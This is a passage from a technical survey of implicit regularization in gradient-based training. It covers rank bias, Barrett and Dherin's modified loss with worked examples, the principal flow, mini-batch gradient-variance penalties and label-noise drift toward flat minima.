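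Two samples can therefore lead to weights that are far apart but have equal training loss on both samples. No strongly convex R can be near its minimum at both sets of weights, so with probability at least 0.1 the output's R exceeds the minimum by a constant amount. The proof requires the number of weights to be at least of order n. Dauber and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to convex problems with far fewer weights.

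For a penalty R that is not strongly convex, Dauber and colleagues prove a weaker result. It concerns the set of weights that do at least as well as the algorithm's output on both training loss and R. With probability at least 0.1, this set is so rich that, on some other convex problem, it contains weights that fit 2n examples perfectly but predict badly. Being in the set therefore does not guarantee good predictions without further facts about the problem. The theorem does not show that weights in the set predict badly on the original problem, and Dauber and colleagues accept that some implicit regularization always exists.

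Kale and colleagues separate stochastic gradient descent from explicit regularization more clearly by requiring only the expected loss to be convex. For every regularizer R chosen in advance, they construct a problem on which minimizing the training loss plus λR leaves a constant excess loss, even if λ depends on the sample, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent achieves the 1/√n rate.

A ridge penalty can fail on the following problem. The loss on each example is plus or minus the length of w − e₁ over a random half of the coordinates, where e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). The sign is positive with probability 0.6 and negative with probability 0.4, so e₁ minimizes the expected loss. With n training examples and more than 2ⁿ coordinates, there is a constant chance that some coordinate is included in every example with a negative sign and in none with a positive sign. Minimizing the training loss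 puts a large weight on this coordinate. A ridge penalty strong enough to prevent that pulls the weights too far from e₁ towards zero.

These results apply to worst-case problems, and the last one depends on individual examples having nonconvex losses. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) prove in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* that, even when each example's loss is convex, full-batch gradient descent can overfit when run for the number of steps that stochastic gradient descent needs to do well, and that adding a penalty to its loss essentially does not change this.

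### Rank and the order of learning

Razin and Cohen propose that rank describes implicit regularization better than norms do. They found that gradient descent also tends towards low rank when it fits a tensor (an array with more than two indices) as a sum of products of vectors, a model that corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. But minimizing rank exactly is computationally hard in the worst case, so they suggest that gradient descent searches for low rank locally.

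*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* describes a procedure for the model UUᵀ, called Greedy Low-Rank Learning, that adds columns to U one at a time. It first trains a U with one column until the gradient vanishes. If the result does not minimize the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, the procedure adds a small column in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains again. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows the same path under regularity conditions, such as a unique best direction at each stage.

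The mechanism is clearest when the data include the whole matrix. Each eigenvalue of UUᵀ then grows towards its target μ as the squared weights did in the noisy-data example, but at half the speed. Starting from size α, it rises sharply at about t = ln(1/α)/(2μ). With targets 1 and 0.1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the rises come at about t = 7 and t = 69, and between them UUᵀ has nearly rank 1. This account predicts the endpoint from the data without any function R, because each stage determines where the next one begins.

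It also explains why stopping early can give a low-rank result even when the fully trained matrix has full rank. Chou and colleagues review proofs that the effective rank stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation during an interval of training if the target's eigenvalues are far enough apart. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies how perturbing the target moves this interval.

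With incomplete data, the theory is well behind the experiments. For two factors, Chou and colleagues report proofs of recovery that require on the order of κ⁶r²d random measurements for a d × d matrix of rank r, where κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. For three or more factors, the problem remains open. Yet in simulations with 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 free parameters, networks with three or four factors needed hardly more than 76 measurements, fewer than networks with two.

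Rank does not work as a general replacement either. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) considers a network with two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and two training examples, all of unit length. If the inputs point in different directions, a solution with a rank-1 first-layer matrix exists, because two neurons with opposite weights can each respond to one input. But if the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart and the targets are linearly independent, gradient flow always ends with a rank-2 matrix when it starts from small weights and fits the data. Two random inputs are that far apart half the time. If the first layer starts at random and the second at zero, the final matrix is not even close to rank 1 with a probability of at least 1/8, rising towards 1/2 as the inputs approach opposite directions.

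Timor and colleagues show that if a sufficiently deep ReLU network fits the data with the smallest possible weight norm, its weight matrices are on average close to rank 1. Gradient flow on the squared loss is not known to find such weights, so the result mainly applies to training with an explicit ridge penalty. For classification, they combine the same argument with Lyu and Li's margin theorem. However, the rank result assumes the largest margin, and that theorem guarantees only first-order optimality.

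For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Chou and colleagues also describe the path that training takes. During *early alignment*, the neurons of a network with small initial weights turn towards a few directions while its outputs are still close to zero. The analysis becomes unreliable once the outputs grow.

Other recent work replaces the fixed penalty with one that can differ between problems. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) gives conditions for checking whether a candidate function can act as an implied penalty for a given loss, using derivatives at a minimum of that loss. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) builds on mirror flows whose convex function changes during training. Rudoler and colleagues estimate penalties from individual trained networks, and these penalties may depend on the data as well as the weights.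 They report the share of the squared loss gradient that the fitted penalty accounts for, but warn that a high share alone does not establish that retraining with the penalty would recover the original weights. Even successful retraining on one data set would not show that the same penalty works on another.

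## Finite step sizes and the modified loss of full-batch gradient descent

Most of the results so far treat training as gradient flow, but gradient descent takes finite steps, each of which leaves the gradient-flow curve. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², describes this departure as a penalty on the squared gradient norm. The derivation also shows for which step sizes this description breaks down.

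### Deriving the penalty

Start gradient flow and gradient descent at the same weights w, and let the flow run for time η, the duration of one step. The flow's velocity is −∇L. Since the gradient changes at a rate of H times the velocity, the flow's acceleration is H∇L. A Taylor expansion puts the flow at

w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + terms of order η³,

while gradient descent arrives at w − η∇L. The gap is of order η², and it arises because gradient descent keeps using the gradient from the start of the step.

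A conventional error analysis would bound this gap. *Backward error analysis*, which Barrett and Dherin trace to Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra in 1960, looks instead for a different equation that the computed steps solve more accurately. The candidate is

dw/dt = −∇L + ηf₁ + η²f₂ + …,

with unknown functions f₁, f₂ and so on. Three steps determine f₁.

1. Over time η, the term ηf₁ moves the weights by η²f₁, and the later terms move them by order η³ or less. The new flow therefore reaches w − η∇L + η²(f₁ + ½H∇L), up to order η³.
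2. This agrees with the gradient descent step if f₁ = −½H∇L.
3. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f₁ = −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected equation is gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Gradient flow on the modified loss approximates each gradient descent step with an error of order η³, compared with η² for gradient flow on L. A fixed training time t contains t/η steps, so on a smooth loss the accumulated errors are of order η² and η, respectively.

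This penalty describes how the smooth curve through the gradient descent steps differs from the curve that gradient flow would have taken. Gradient descent never computes the penalty's gradient, since each update is exactly −η∇L.

The gradient of the modified loss is (I + (η/2)H)∇L. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, the modified flow moves 1 + ηλ/2 times as fast as gradient flow at the same point. It descends faster in directions of high curvature and escapes more slowly along directions of negative curvature.

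### Checking it on a quadratic

For a single weight with L = ½Sw², the curvature S is also the sharpness. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηS. Over time η, gradient flow on L multiplies w by e^(−ηS), and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−ηS − (ηS)²/2). The table compares these factors.

| ηS | Gradient descent step | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
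| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.5353 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.2231 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1496 | 0.0246 |

At ηS = 0.1 the correction removes more than 90% of the error, reducing it from 0.0048 to 0.0003. Halving the step size divides gradient flow's error by about 4, to 0.0012, and the modified flow's by about 8, to 0.00004, as their predicted orders imply.

At ηS = 1.9, gradient descent is still stable because ηS is below 2, but each step jumps over the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. The modified flow multiplies the weight by about 0.02 per step. After ten steps, the weight has 35% of its original size under gradient descent and about 10⁻¹⁶ of it under the modified flow. Neither flow reproduces the alternating sign, but gradient flow has a smaller error in the size of the weight, because the correction speeds up the decay where gradient descent's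 decay has become slow.

The corrections f₁, f₂ and so on cannot fix this if they vanish at the minimum. When a flow's velocity depends only on the current weight, the weight has to pass through zero to change sign, but its velocity there is zero, so it stops. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* that both gradient flow and the modified flow therefore predict convergence near a minimum, whatever the step size.

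### What the penalty does to two weights

Barrett and Dherin's smallest example with many exact fits has two weights a and b and predicts abx for an input x. With one training example, the error is r = abx − y and the loss is L = ½r². The gradient is rx·(b, a), whose squared length is 2x²(a² + b²)L. The modified loss is therefore

L · (1 + (η/2)(a² + b²)x²).

The penalty is the loss times (a² + b²)x²·η/2. Like the ridge regression penalty, it contains the squared length of the weight vector, but it is zero at every exact fit. If training starts at an exact fit, where ab = y/x, the weights therefore do not change, however large they are.

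Training that starts elsewhere can end at a different point because of the penalty. Under gradient flow, a² and b² change at the same rate, −2rxab, so a² − b² stays constant and determines the endpoint. A gradient descent step takes a to a − ηrxb and b to b − ηrxa. When we square these, the cross terms cancel in the difference, and the step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²x²r².

The modified flow shrinks a² − b² at the relative rate ηx²r², which over one step gives the same factor to leading order. Training ends with ab = y/x, and (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², so the final weights have a smaller norm when a² and b² are closer together.

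One of Barrett and Dherin's runs starts at (2.8, 3.5) and uses x = 1, y = 0.6 and η = 0.025. The table gives the endpoints for these settings.

| Path | Final a | Final b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.283 | 2.119 | 4.57 |
| Modified flow | 0.293 | 2.050 | 4.29 |
| Gradient descent | 0.297 | 2.023 | 4.18 |

The modified flow accounts for nearly three quarters of the reduction in a² + b². It does not account for the rest because the initial sharpness is about 29, so ηS is about 0.73, and the correction is only rough at such values, as the quadratic example showed.

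Gradient descent stops far from the shortest exact fit, which has a = b ≈ 0.775 and a² + b² = 1.2. The difference a² − b² shrinks only while the error is large, and the first step produces more than half of the change. If training instead starts at (0.72, 2.22), where the difference is the same but the error is only 1, it ends with a² + b² of about 4.56, almost exactly where gradient flow ends. An ordinary penalty on the length of the weights would keep pulling them towards the shortest fit from either start.

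In this model the shorter fits are also the flatter ones, because the sharpness at an exact fit is (a² + b²)x². Barrett and Dherin predict more generally that larger steps lead to flatter minima. They reason that because ‖∇L‖ is the slope of the loss surface, the penalty favours paths with shallow slopes, which should tend to end in flat regions. They add that one can construct losses where this fails. One example is a loss whose minima are all equally flat, as in linear regression.

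They also prove that every local minimum of L remains a local minimum of the modified loss, and that if L is never negative, the two losses are zero at the same points. At step sizes where the approximation is good, the penalty therefore does not help training escape a poor local minimum. It also adds few new stationary points, because where ∇L is nonzero, the modified gradient (I + (η/2)H)∇L can be zero only if the Hessian H has an eigenvalue of exactly −2/η.

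With η = 0.18, ηS is about 5 at the same starting point. The first step multiplies a² − b² by about −1.7 instead of shrinking it. Gradient descent then jumps back and forth across the curve of exact fits until it happens to land where the gradient is small, and it converges near (−2.32, −0.26). At that point a² + b² is about 5.43, compared with 4.57 for gradient flow, so the larger step size leads to a sharper minimum in this run. Barrett and Dherin note that backward error analysis no longer applies at this step size.

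### Corrections of higher order

Matching the next power of η gives

f₂ = −⅓H²∇L − (1/12)∇³L[∇L, ∇L],

where the last term applies the third derivatives of the loss twice to the gradient. On a quadratic the third derivatives are zero and the whole series can be summed. After k steps the weight in the one-weight example is (1 − ηS)^k times its starting value, which is e^(t·ln(1−ηS)/η) at time t = kη. The exact flow is thus

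dw/dt = (ln(1 − ηS)/η)·w.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) introduces backward error analysis with the same argument. Expanding log(1 − ηS)/η in powers of η gives −(S + ηS²/2 + η²S³/3 + …). The first two terms are the modified flow. At ηS = 0.1, the exact modified loss is 1.0536 times L, and keeping only the first correction gives 1.05 times L.

The series converges only for ηS < 1. At ηS = 1 a single step reaches the minimum, which no flow with a finite rate can do, and for larger values the logarithm of 1 − ηS is not a real number. The expansion therefore breaks down at half the step size at which gradient descent becomes unstable. Past that point, adding terms can make the magnitude of the predicted factor less accurate. With ηS = 1.9, including f₂ changes the factor from 0.0246 to 0.0025, while the real step gives −0.9. Rosca and colleagues show that on any quadratic with a minimum,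 the loss never rises along a flow cut off after any number of terms, even when gradient descent diverges.

For other losses the series usually diverges at every step size, so one has to truncate it. Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem by Hairer and Lubich for the range in which this works. If the gradient is analytic and its norm is at most M within distance R of the starting point, then for step sizes below a constant times R/M, truncating the series at the best place gives a flow that stays exponentially close to the steps. The theorem does not establish that the best place is after the first correction. Barrett and Dherin call the corresponding limit on η difficult to calculate, and use experiments to argue that the useful range overlaps substantially with the step sizes common in deep learning.

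The first correction can be written as a penalty because it is the gradient of a function, but the second correction generally is not a gradient. A combination of H²∇L and ∇³L[∇L, ∇L] is a gradient for every loss only if the first coefficient is twice the second, and here the coefficients are 1/3 and 1/12. In the two-weight model, the condition for a gradient fails wherever the loss is nonzero and a² differs from b². Barrett and Dherin's general recursion for higher terms assumes that all corrections are gradients. This is true for quadratic losses, because their third derivatives vanish. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that full-batch training with momentum also follows no modified loss beyond the first correction. In general, then, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a modified loss only to first order in η.

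Even the first correction is not unique. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, observe that the matching argument fixes f₁ only at the point wₖ where the step begins. One may just as well use the loss

L(w) + (η/2)∇L(wₖ)·∇L(w),

which changes from step to step and has an error of the same order. On the quadratic with ηS = 0.1 it gives a factor of 0.9001, closer to the true 0.9 than the 0.9003 of the usual modified loss. At ηS = 1.9 it gives −0.66, because a velocity that also depends on wₖ need not vanish at the minimum.

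If such dependence is unrestricted, a modified loss can match every step without showing which solutions gradient descent favors. For example, gradient flow on the linear function ∇L(wₖ)·w reproduces every step exactly, for any loss and any step size. The gradient-norm penalty is informative because it is the same function of the weights at every step. Rosca and Deisenroth use the dependence for sequences of mini-batch steps, where a correction that depends only on the current weights cannot in general be written as a loss.

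### A flow through complex numbers

Rosca and colleagues keep the requirement that the velocity depends only on the current weights, and allow those weights to be complex numbers. From each correction they retain the part that contains only first and second derivatives, which is −(1/(p + 1))·H^p∇L at order η^p. Summing over all orders gives what they call the *principal flow*,

dw/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (∇L·uᵢ) uᵢ,

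where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the uᵢ its unit eigenvectors. If λᵢ is 0, the bracket takes its limiting value of −1, as in gradient flow.

Along each direction, the weights decay smoothly when λᵢ < 1/η, because the coefficient is real and negative. When λᵢ lies between 1/η and 2/η, the logarithm equals ln(ηλᵢ − 1) + iπ. Its real part is negative and shrinks the weights, while its imaginary part reverses their sign at each step by rotating them half a turn. When λᵢ is above 2/η, the real part is positive and the oscillation grows.

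On a quadratic, the principal flow passes exactly through every gradient descent step. In the one-weight example with ηS = 1.9, a weight that starts at 1 is at about 0.95i halfway through the step and at −0.9 at the end, so it goes around zero instead of through it. The real part of the flow's coefficient changes sign at the stability limit 2/η, which the modified flow does not capture.

Rosca and colleagues tested the principal flow on networks, where it is only approximate because it omits the third and higher derivatives. They trained a five-layer network with ten units per layer on the small Iris data set until its sharpness reached 2/η. At that point, the principal flow predicted the weights after the next step better than gradient flow and the modified flow did. It also predicted the actual increases in the loss, whereas the other two flows predicted decreases. For a convolutional network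 on CIFAR-10, the whole flow took too much computation, since it needs every eigenvalue of the Hessian many times per step. They instead predicted how the gradient's component along the sharpest direction would change from one step to the next. The principal flow was again the most accurate, although its predictions got worse at large step sizes when that component was large.

The flow becomes less accurate over many steps. On a quadratic, the weights return to real values at the end of each step, but on other losses they may not once the sharpness exceeds 1/η, and any remaining imaginary parts add to the error. In the experiments, the error grew noticeably when the sharpness was above 2/η. Rosca and colleagues therefore recommend using the flow to study a few steps at a time. The flow also cannot always be written as the gradient of a real-valued loss, so despite its greater accuracy, it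 does not always correspond to adding a penalty to the loss. Regis and Chewi avoid complex numbers by applying the usual first correction to the average of two successive iterates, which changes slowly even while the iterates oscillate.

### How well the modified loss fits real training

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks of 50 to 1,600 units per layer on MNIST, with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared networks that fitted all the training data, measuring each when its test accuracy peaked. Networks trained with larger step sizes had smaller gradients, lay in flatter regions of the loss surface and had higher test accuracy. The pattern held for both mini-batch and full-batch training, so mini-batch noise cannot be the only cause.

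They also report that larger networks are more strongly regularized, but this depends on how they divide the penalty into two factors. They define the penalty's strength as ηm/4, where m is the number of weights, and multiply it by the average squared component of the gradient, ‖∇L‖²/m. The m cancels, so the penalty is (η/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size.

These experiments compare properties of trained networks, and other effects of the step size could produce the same correlations. A more direct test is to measure how far the weights move away from each flow. Rosca and colleagues ran gradient flow from the weights at each step and found that its distance from the next gradient descent iterate correlated strongly with ‖H∇L‖, as the leading term of the derivation predicts. This supports the correction over a single step.

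The best evidence for whole trajectories comes from the 2025 version of *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), in which Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a subset of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They used the squared loss and η = 0.01, so the stability limit 2/η was 200, and they simulated gradient flow and the modified flow alongside the training run.

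While the sharpness was below 200, the modified flow was visibly more accurate than gradient flow. Its weights stayed closer to those of gradient descent, and it better predicted the training loss, the squared gradient length and the network's outputs on two examples. But the improvement was slight, because gradient flow was already a good approximation.

After the sharpness reached 200, both flows moved far from gradient descent, and neither gave reasonable predictions of the loss or the outputs. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow in deep learning arises in this phase, from oscillations that reduce the curvature. They add that the principal flow cannot track the long-run path in this phase either.

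The sharpness of a network tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, so a step size that is moderate at the start may not remain so. This weakens Barrett and Dherin's argument that their approximation covers the usual range of step sizes. Lowering η raises the limit on sharpness but also shrinks the penalty in the modified loss in proportion.

Cohen and colleagues leave the penalty out of their continuous model for simplicity. They suggest that including it might improve the model during the first few steps, when gradients are large. They also suggest that the penalty may matter more when training with momentum, because momentum strengthens it.

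## Mini-batch noise as a penalty on gradient variance and curvature

Barrett and Dherin's gradient-norm penalty describes full-batch training. Most training uses mini-batches, and the differences between their gradients add a second term to the modified loss. If these differences remain once the model fits its data as well as it can, they also move the weights slowly among equally good solutions, often towards lower curvature but sometimes towards higher.

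### One epoch of shuffled batches

Practitioners usually shuffle the training set and work through it batch by batch, so each epoch uses every example once. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derives the modified loss for this procedure. Let m = n/B be the number of batches, and let gⱼ and Hⱼ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch j at the weights w where the epoch starts.

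1. Each step uses a gradient at weights that earlier steps have already moved. To second order in η, the epoch ends at w − mη∇L + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ, where the sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.
2. Over all possible orders of the batches, k comes before j half the time. The average of the sum is therefore ½(m²H∇L − Σⱼ Hⱼgⱼ).
3. Gradient flow on L over the same time mη ends at w − mη∇L + ½m²η²H∇L. The average epoch differs from this by −½η² Σⱼ Hⱼgⱼ, which equals −¼η² Σⱼ ∇‖gⱼ‖².
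4. A small penalty P added to L would shift the flow by −mη∇P over the epoch, so the two agree if P = (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ‖².

The average epoch therefore follows gradient flow on

L(w) + (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ(w)‖².

The penalty is η/4 times the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients. It arises because each mini-batch step uses a gradient computed once, at the start of the step, while gradient flow updates the gradient continuously. With a single batch, it reduces to the gradient-norm penalty.

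Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples, one with input 1 and target 1, the other with input 2 and target 0. No weight fits both, and L has its minimum at w = 0.2. With B = 1 and η = 0.02, the average weight at the end of each epoch converges to 0.1951, and the modified loss has its minimum at 0.1954. The batch gradients are w − 1 and 4w, and the sum of their squares is smallest at w ≈ 0.06, so the penalty pulls the weight below 0.2. If training instead draws each example at random with replacement, the average weight converges to 0.2, the same value that full-batch gradient descent converges to.

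The result describes an average over batch orders, so a single run can deviate from it. Smith and colleagues note that running an epoch and then repeating its batches in reverse order cancels the effect of the order at this level of accuracy. Rosca and Deisenroth instead keep the actual batches and their order. For two steps, their modified loss contains a term that decreases as the dot product between the second batch's gradient and the first batch's gradient at the starting weights grows. This term describes a short stretch of training in more detail, but it depends on the starting weights, so it does not define one preference over all weights.

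### Gradient variance and batch size

The mean squared length of the batch gradients is the squared length of their mean plus their variance around it. Smith and colleagues average over random ways of dividing the data into batches, which gives

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + ((n − B)/(n − 1)) · (η/4B) · Γ.

Here Γ is the variance of the per-example gradients, the mean squared distance between each example's gradient and ∇L. The middle term is the gradient-norm penalty. The variance term favours weights at which the examples have similar gradients.

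At an interpolating solution every per-example gradient is zero, so both penalties are zero and don't favor one such solution over another. When the model cannot fit all the data, every local minimum of L is still a local minimum of the modified loss for full-batch training, but Γ can move the minimum, as the one-weight example shows.

If the examples' gradients differ a lot and B is much smaller than n, the variance term dominates and the penalty depends on the step size and batch size only through their ratio η/B. Doubling both the batch size and the step size should then leave the implicit regularization unchanged. Practitioners already scaled the two together, which is called the *linear scaling rule*. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found similar test accuracies for different batch sizes at the same η/B, as long as B was not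 too large. For very large batches the gradient-norm penalty dominates, so the rule should fail and the best step size should stop depending on B.

The derivation drops terms of order (ηn/B)³, so it needs both ηn/B and its product with the curvature to be small. In the one-weight example with η = 0.2, ηn/B is 0.4 and the modified loss accounts for less than two thirds of the shift in the average weight. Networks are much further from the assumed range. The best step size for Smith and colleagues' Wide-ResNet was 1/64 at batch size 32, so with 50,000 training images ηn/B is about 24. They call the assumption extreme and say higher-order terms may matter in practice. If η/B is held constant, the approximation doesn't get worse as batches shrink, but it does get worse as the data set grows.

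*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) removes the limit on curvature but still assumes that the weights move only a little. The result is a penalty on gradient variance that acts mainly along flat directions of the loss, while along sharply curved directions the average path resembles that of sampling with replacement. For shuffled batches, this predicts a steady push along flat regions towards lower gradient variance and a faster escape from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. Escaping along a direction of curvature −c takes on the order of 1/c epochs, because the penalty's gradient usually isn't zero at the saddle and pushes the weights off it.

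### Noise as a temperature

An older account ignores the order of the batches and treats every mini-batch gradient as the full gradient plus independent normal noise. If C is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, one step adds noise with covariance η²C/B. Over a time η, the following *stochastic differential equation* produces the same amount of noise:

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · C^(1/2) dW,

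where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent. The noise depends on η and B only through their ratio, which authors call the *temperature* by analogy with the thermal motion of particles.

The linear scaling rule follows because multiplying η and B by the same factor leaves the equation unchanged. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) explains the rule this way, and *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives it by adding up consecutive steps. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that the equation alone can suggest the wrong rule. Even for SGD, the equation doesn't show that training with the larger step size moves proportionally faster per step.

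The temperature view also suggests why training tends toward flat minima. Suppose the model has one weight and the noise has variance 1 everywhere. In the long run, the probability of finding the weight at w is proportional to e^(−2L(w)/T), where T = η/B. If two valleys are equally deep but have curvatures 1 and 100, the flatter one is ten times as wide and holds ten times the probability. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) credits Jastrzebski and colleagues and Smith and Le with the idea that this temperature lets training leave sharp valleys. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) obtains a similar long-run distribution for noise whose covariance follows the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. This noise favours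 minima with low curvature relative to that matrix.

Training may never reach its long-run behavior, though. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that moving between separate valleys should in general take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) therefore drops the long-run assumption. In its account, the weights move between valleys early in training and then settle in one. Stronger noise delays the settling, which makes the weights more likely to end up in a flatter valley.

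Smith and colleagues raise two objections to the temperature view. First, when each epoch uses every example once, the noise cancels to first order in η by the end of the epoch, so assuming independent noise gives the wrong noise size. Second, SGD approaches the stochastic differential equation only as η goes to zero. At a fixed batch size, the temperature then also goes to zero, and the equation reduces to gradient flow. A useful temperature therefore requires a finite step size, which has effects that the equation omits.

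### Repeating steps on the same batch

They designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. It replaces the single step of size η on each batch with q steps of size α = η/q on that batch. To first order in η, this gives the same movement and noise, so the stochastic differential equation does not change.

Repeating steps on the same batch changes the modified loss. Later gradients on a batch are computed after its earlier steps, which restores all but a fraction 1/q of the terms Hⱼgⱼ. The penalty falls to α/4 times the mean squared batch gradient. At a fixed effective step size η, sixteen repeats therefore reduce the penalty to a sixteenth of its single-step value, while the temperature stays the same.

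Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 32, trying a range of step sizes α for each q. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with q = 1 to 88.8% with q = 16, even though the run with sixteen repeats made sixteen times as many updates. Accuracy also fell as q increased when they fixed the number of updates, and when they tuned both the step size and the training length for each q.

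The result is hard to explain if temperature is the main cause of the accuracy gain, since a well-tuned run with q = 16 could have used the same temperature as the best ordinary run, unless training at that temperature was unstable. The largest stable α did fall as q grew. The experiment therefore shows that the size of individual steps matters, but not that the gradient penalty is the reason. Larger steps also cause oscillations, which the modified loss leaves out, and Smith and colleagues say it remains open whether these contribute. In a separate test, adding the penalty to the loss while training at a small step size also improved accuracy.

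### Drift along the zero-loss weights

An overparameterized model usually has a curve or surface of weights with zero loss. If training reaches it, every mini-batch gradient is zero and SGD stops there. With *label noise*, the trainer adds a fresh random error to the batch's targets at each step, for example +σ or −σ with equal probability, so the gradients never settle to zero and the weights keep moving. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found that the weights then drift along the zero-loss set in a consistent direction, even though the noise averages to zero.

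The direction of the drift depends on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and so measures total curvature. For the squared loss on the zero-loss set, the trace equals the squared length of the model's output gradient, averaged over examples.

1. The noise pushes the weights off the zero-loss set and the loss pulls them back. Along a direction of curvature s, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηs and adds noise of variance η²σ²s/B. The variance of the displacement settles at ησ²/(B(2 − ηs)), which is about ησ²/(2B) for small steps, whatever the curvature.
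2. The loss rises more steeply around some zero-loss points than around others. A displaced weight vector therefore has a gradient that points partly along the set. Averaged over the displacements, this gradient is about (ησ²/4B)∇tr(H).
3. Nothing pulls the weights back along the set itself, so the small steps add up, and the weights move towards points with a smaller trace.

Near the zero-loss set, SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on L + (ησ²/4B)·tr(H). The variance term that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled batches gives the same expression, because with targets perturbed by ±σ the gradient variance Γ is σ²·tr(H) at zero loss. Unlike the gradient-norm penalty, this penalty does not vanish at zero loss, so it can favor some interpolating solutions over others. In linear regression, the Hessian is constant, so the penalty causes no drift.

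Blanc and colleagues proved that a zero-loss point is stable under label noise exactly when it is a local minimum of the trace within the zero-loss set. Their analysis covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move only a distance of order η^0.4. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, linked many such stretches to show that training started near zero loss comes close to a stationary point of the penalized loss within a polynomial number of steps. Li, Wang and Arora studied about 1/η² steps, the time the drift needs to move the weights a fixed distance. They proved that, in the limit of small η, the weights follow gradient flow on the trace, restricted to the zero-loss set.

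Damian and colleagues also allow larger steps of up to nearly 2 divided by the sharpness. The term for each eigenvalue s then becomes −(σ²/2B)·ln(1 − ηs/2), which is close to (ησ²/4B)·s when ηs is small but grows faster than linearly as ηs increases. At ηs = 1.8 it is about 2.6 times the small-step value, so large steps penalize the largest eigenvalues most.

They tested the drift with a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They started from two sets of weights that fitted all the training labels but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either one. Training with randomly flipped labels escaped from both, matching the accuracy of normal SGD training from the first and coming within 1% of it from the second. The Hessian trace fell during this training and correlated strongly with test accuracy. The experiment used the cross-entropy loss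 and ten classes, whereas the classification theorem covers two classes.

### Balancing two weights

The two-weight model that predicts abx shows the drift explicitly. For one example with x = 1, the Hessian trace at an exact fit is a² + b². As before, a step with error r multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so without label noise a² − b² stops shrinking once the model fits. With label noise of size σ, r² stays at about σ² or slightly above, so each step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − η²σ², and a and b approach the same size.

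For the target 0.6, gradient flow reached a point where a² + b² = 4.57. If training continues from there with η = 0.025 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance falls by a factor of e roughly every 6,400 steps. After 6,400 steps a² + b² is about 2.0, and after 20,000 it is about 1.2, the smallest value on the zero-loss curve.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls this the law of balance and extends it to other models in which scaling up one group of weights and scaling down another can leave the loss unchanged. It finds that noise added directly to the weights, unlike label or mini-batch noise, makes them wander without limit along the zero-loss set. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) covers a wider class of such symmetries and finds that, without weight decay, SGD settles where the gradient noise in the different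 groups balances. In a deep network, the noise balances between layers.

In larger models, a small Hessian trace can mean a simple solution. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, using the model UUᵀ and starting from the identity matrix. Training soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η². For random measurements, the Hessian trace is on average a multiple of the nuclear norm, so a small trace favours low rank.

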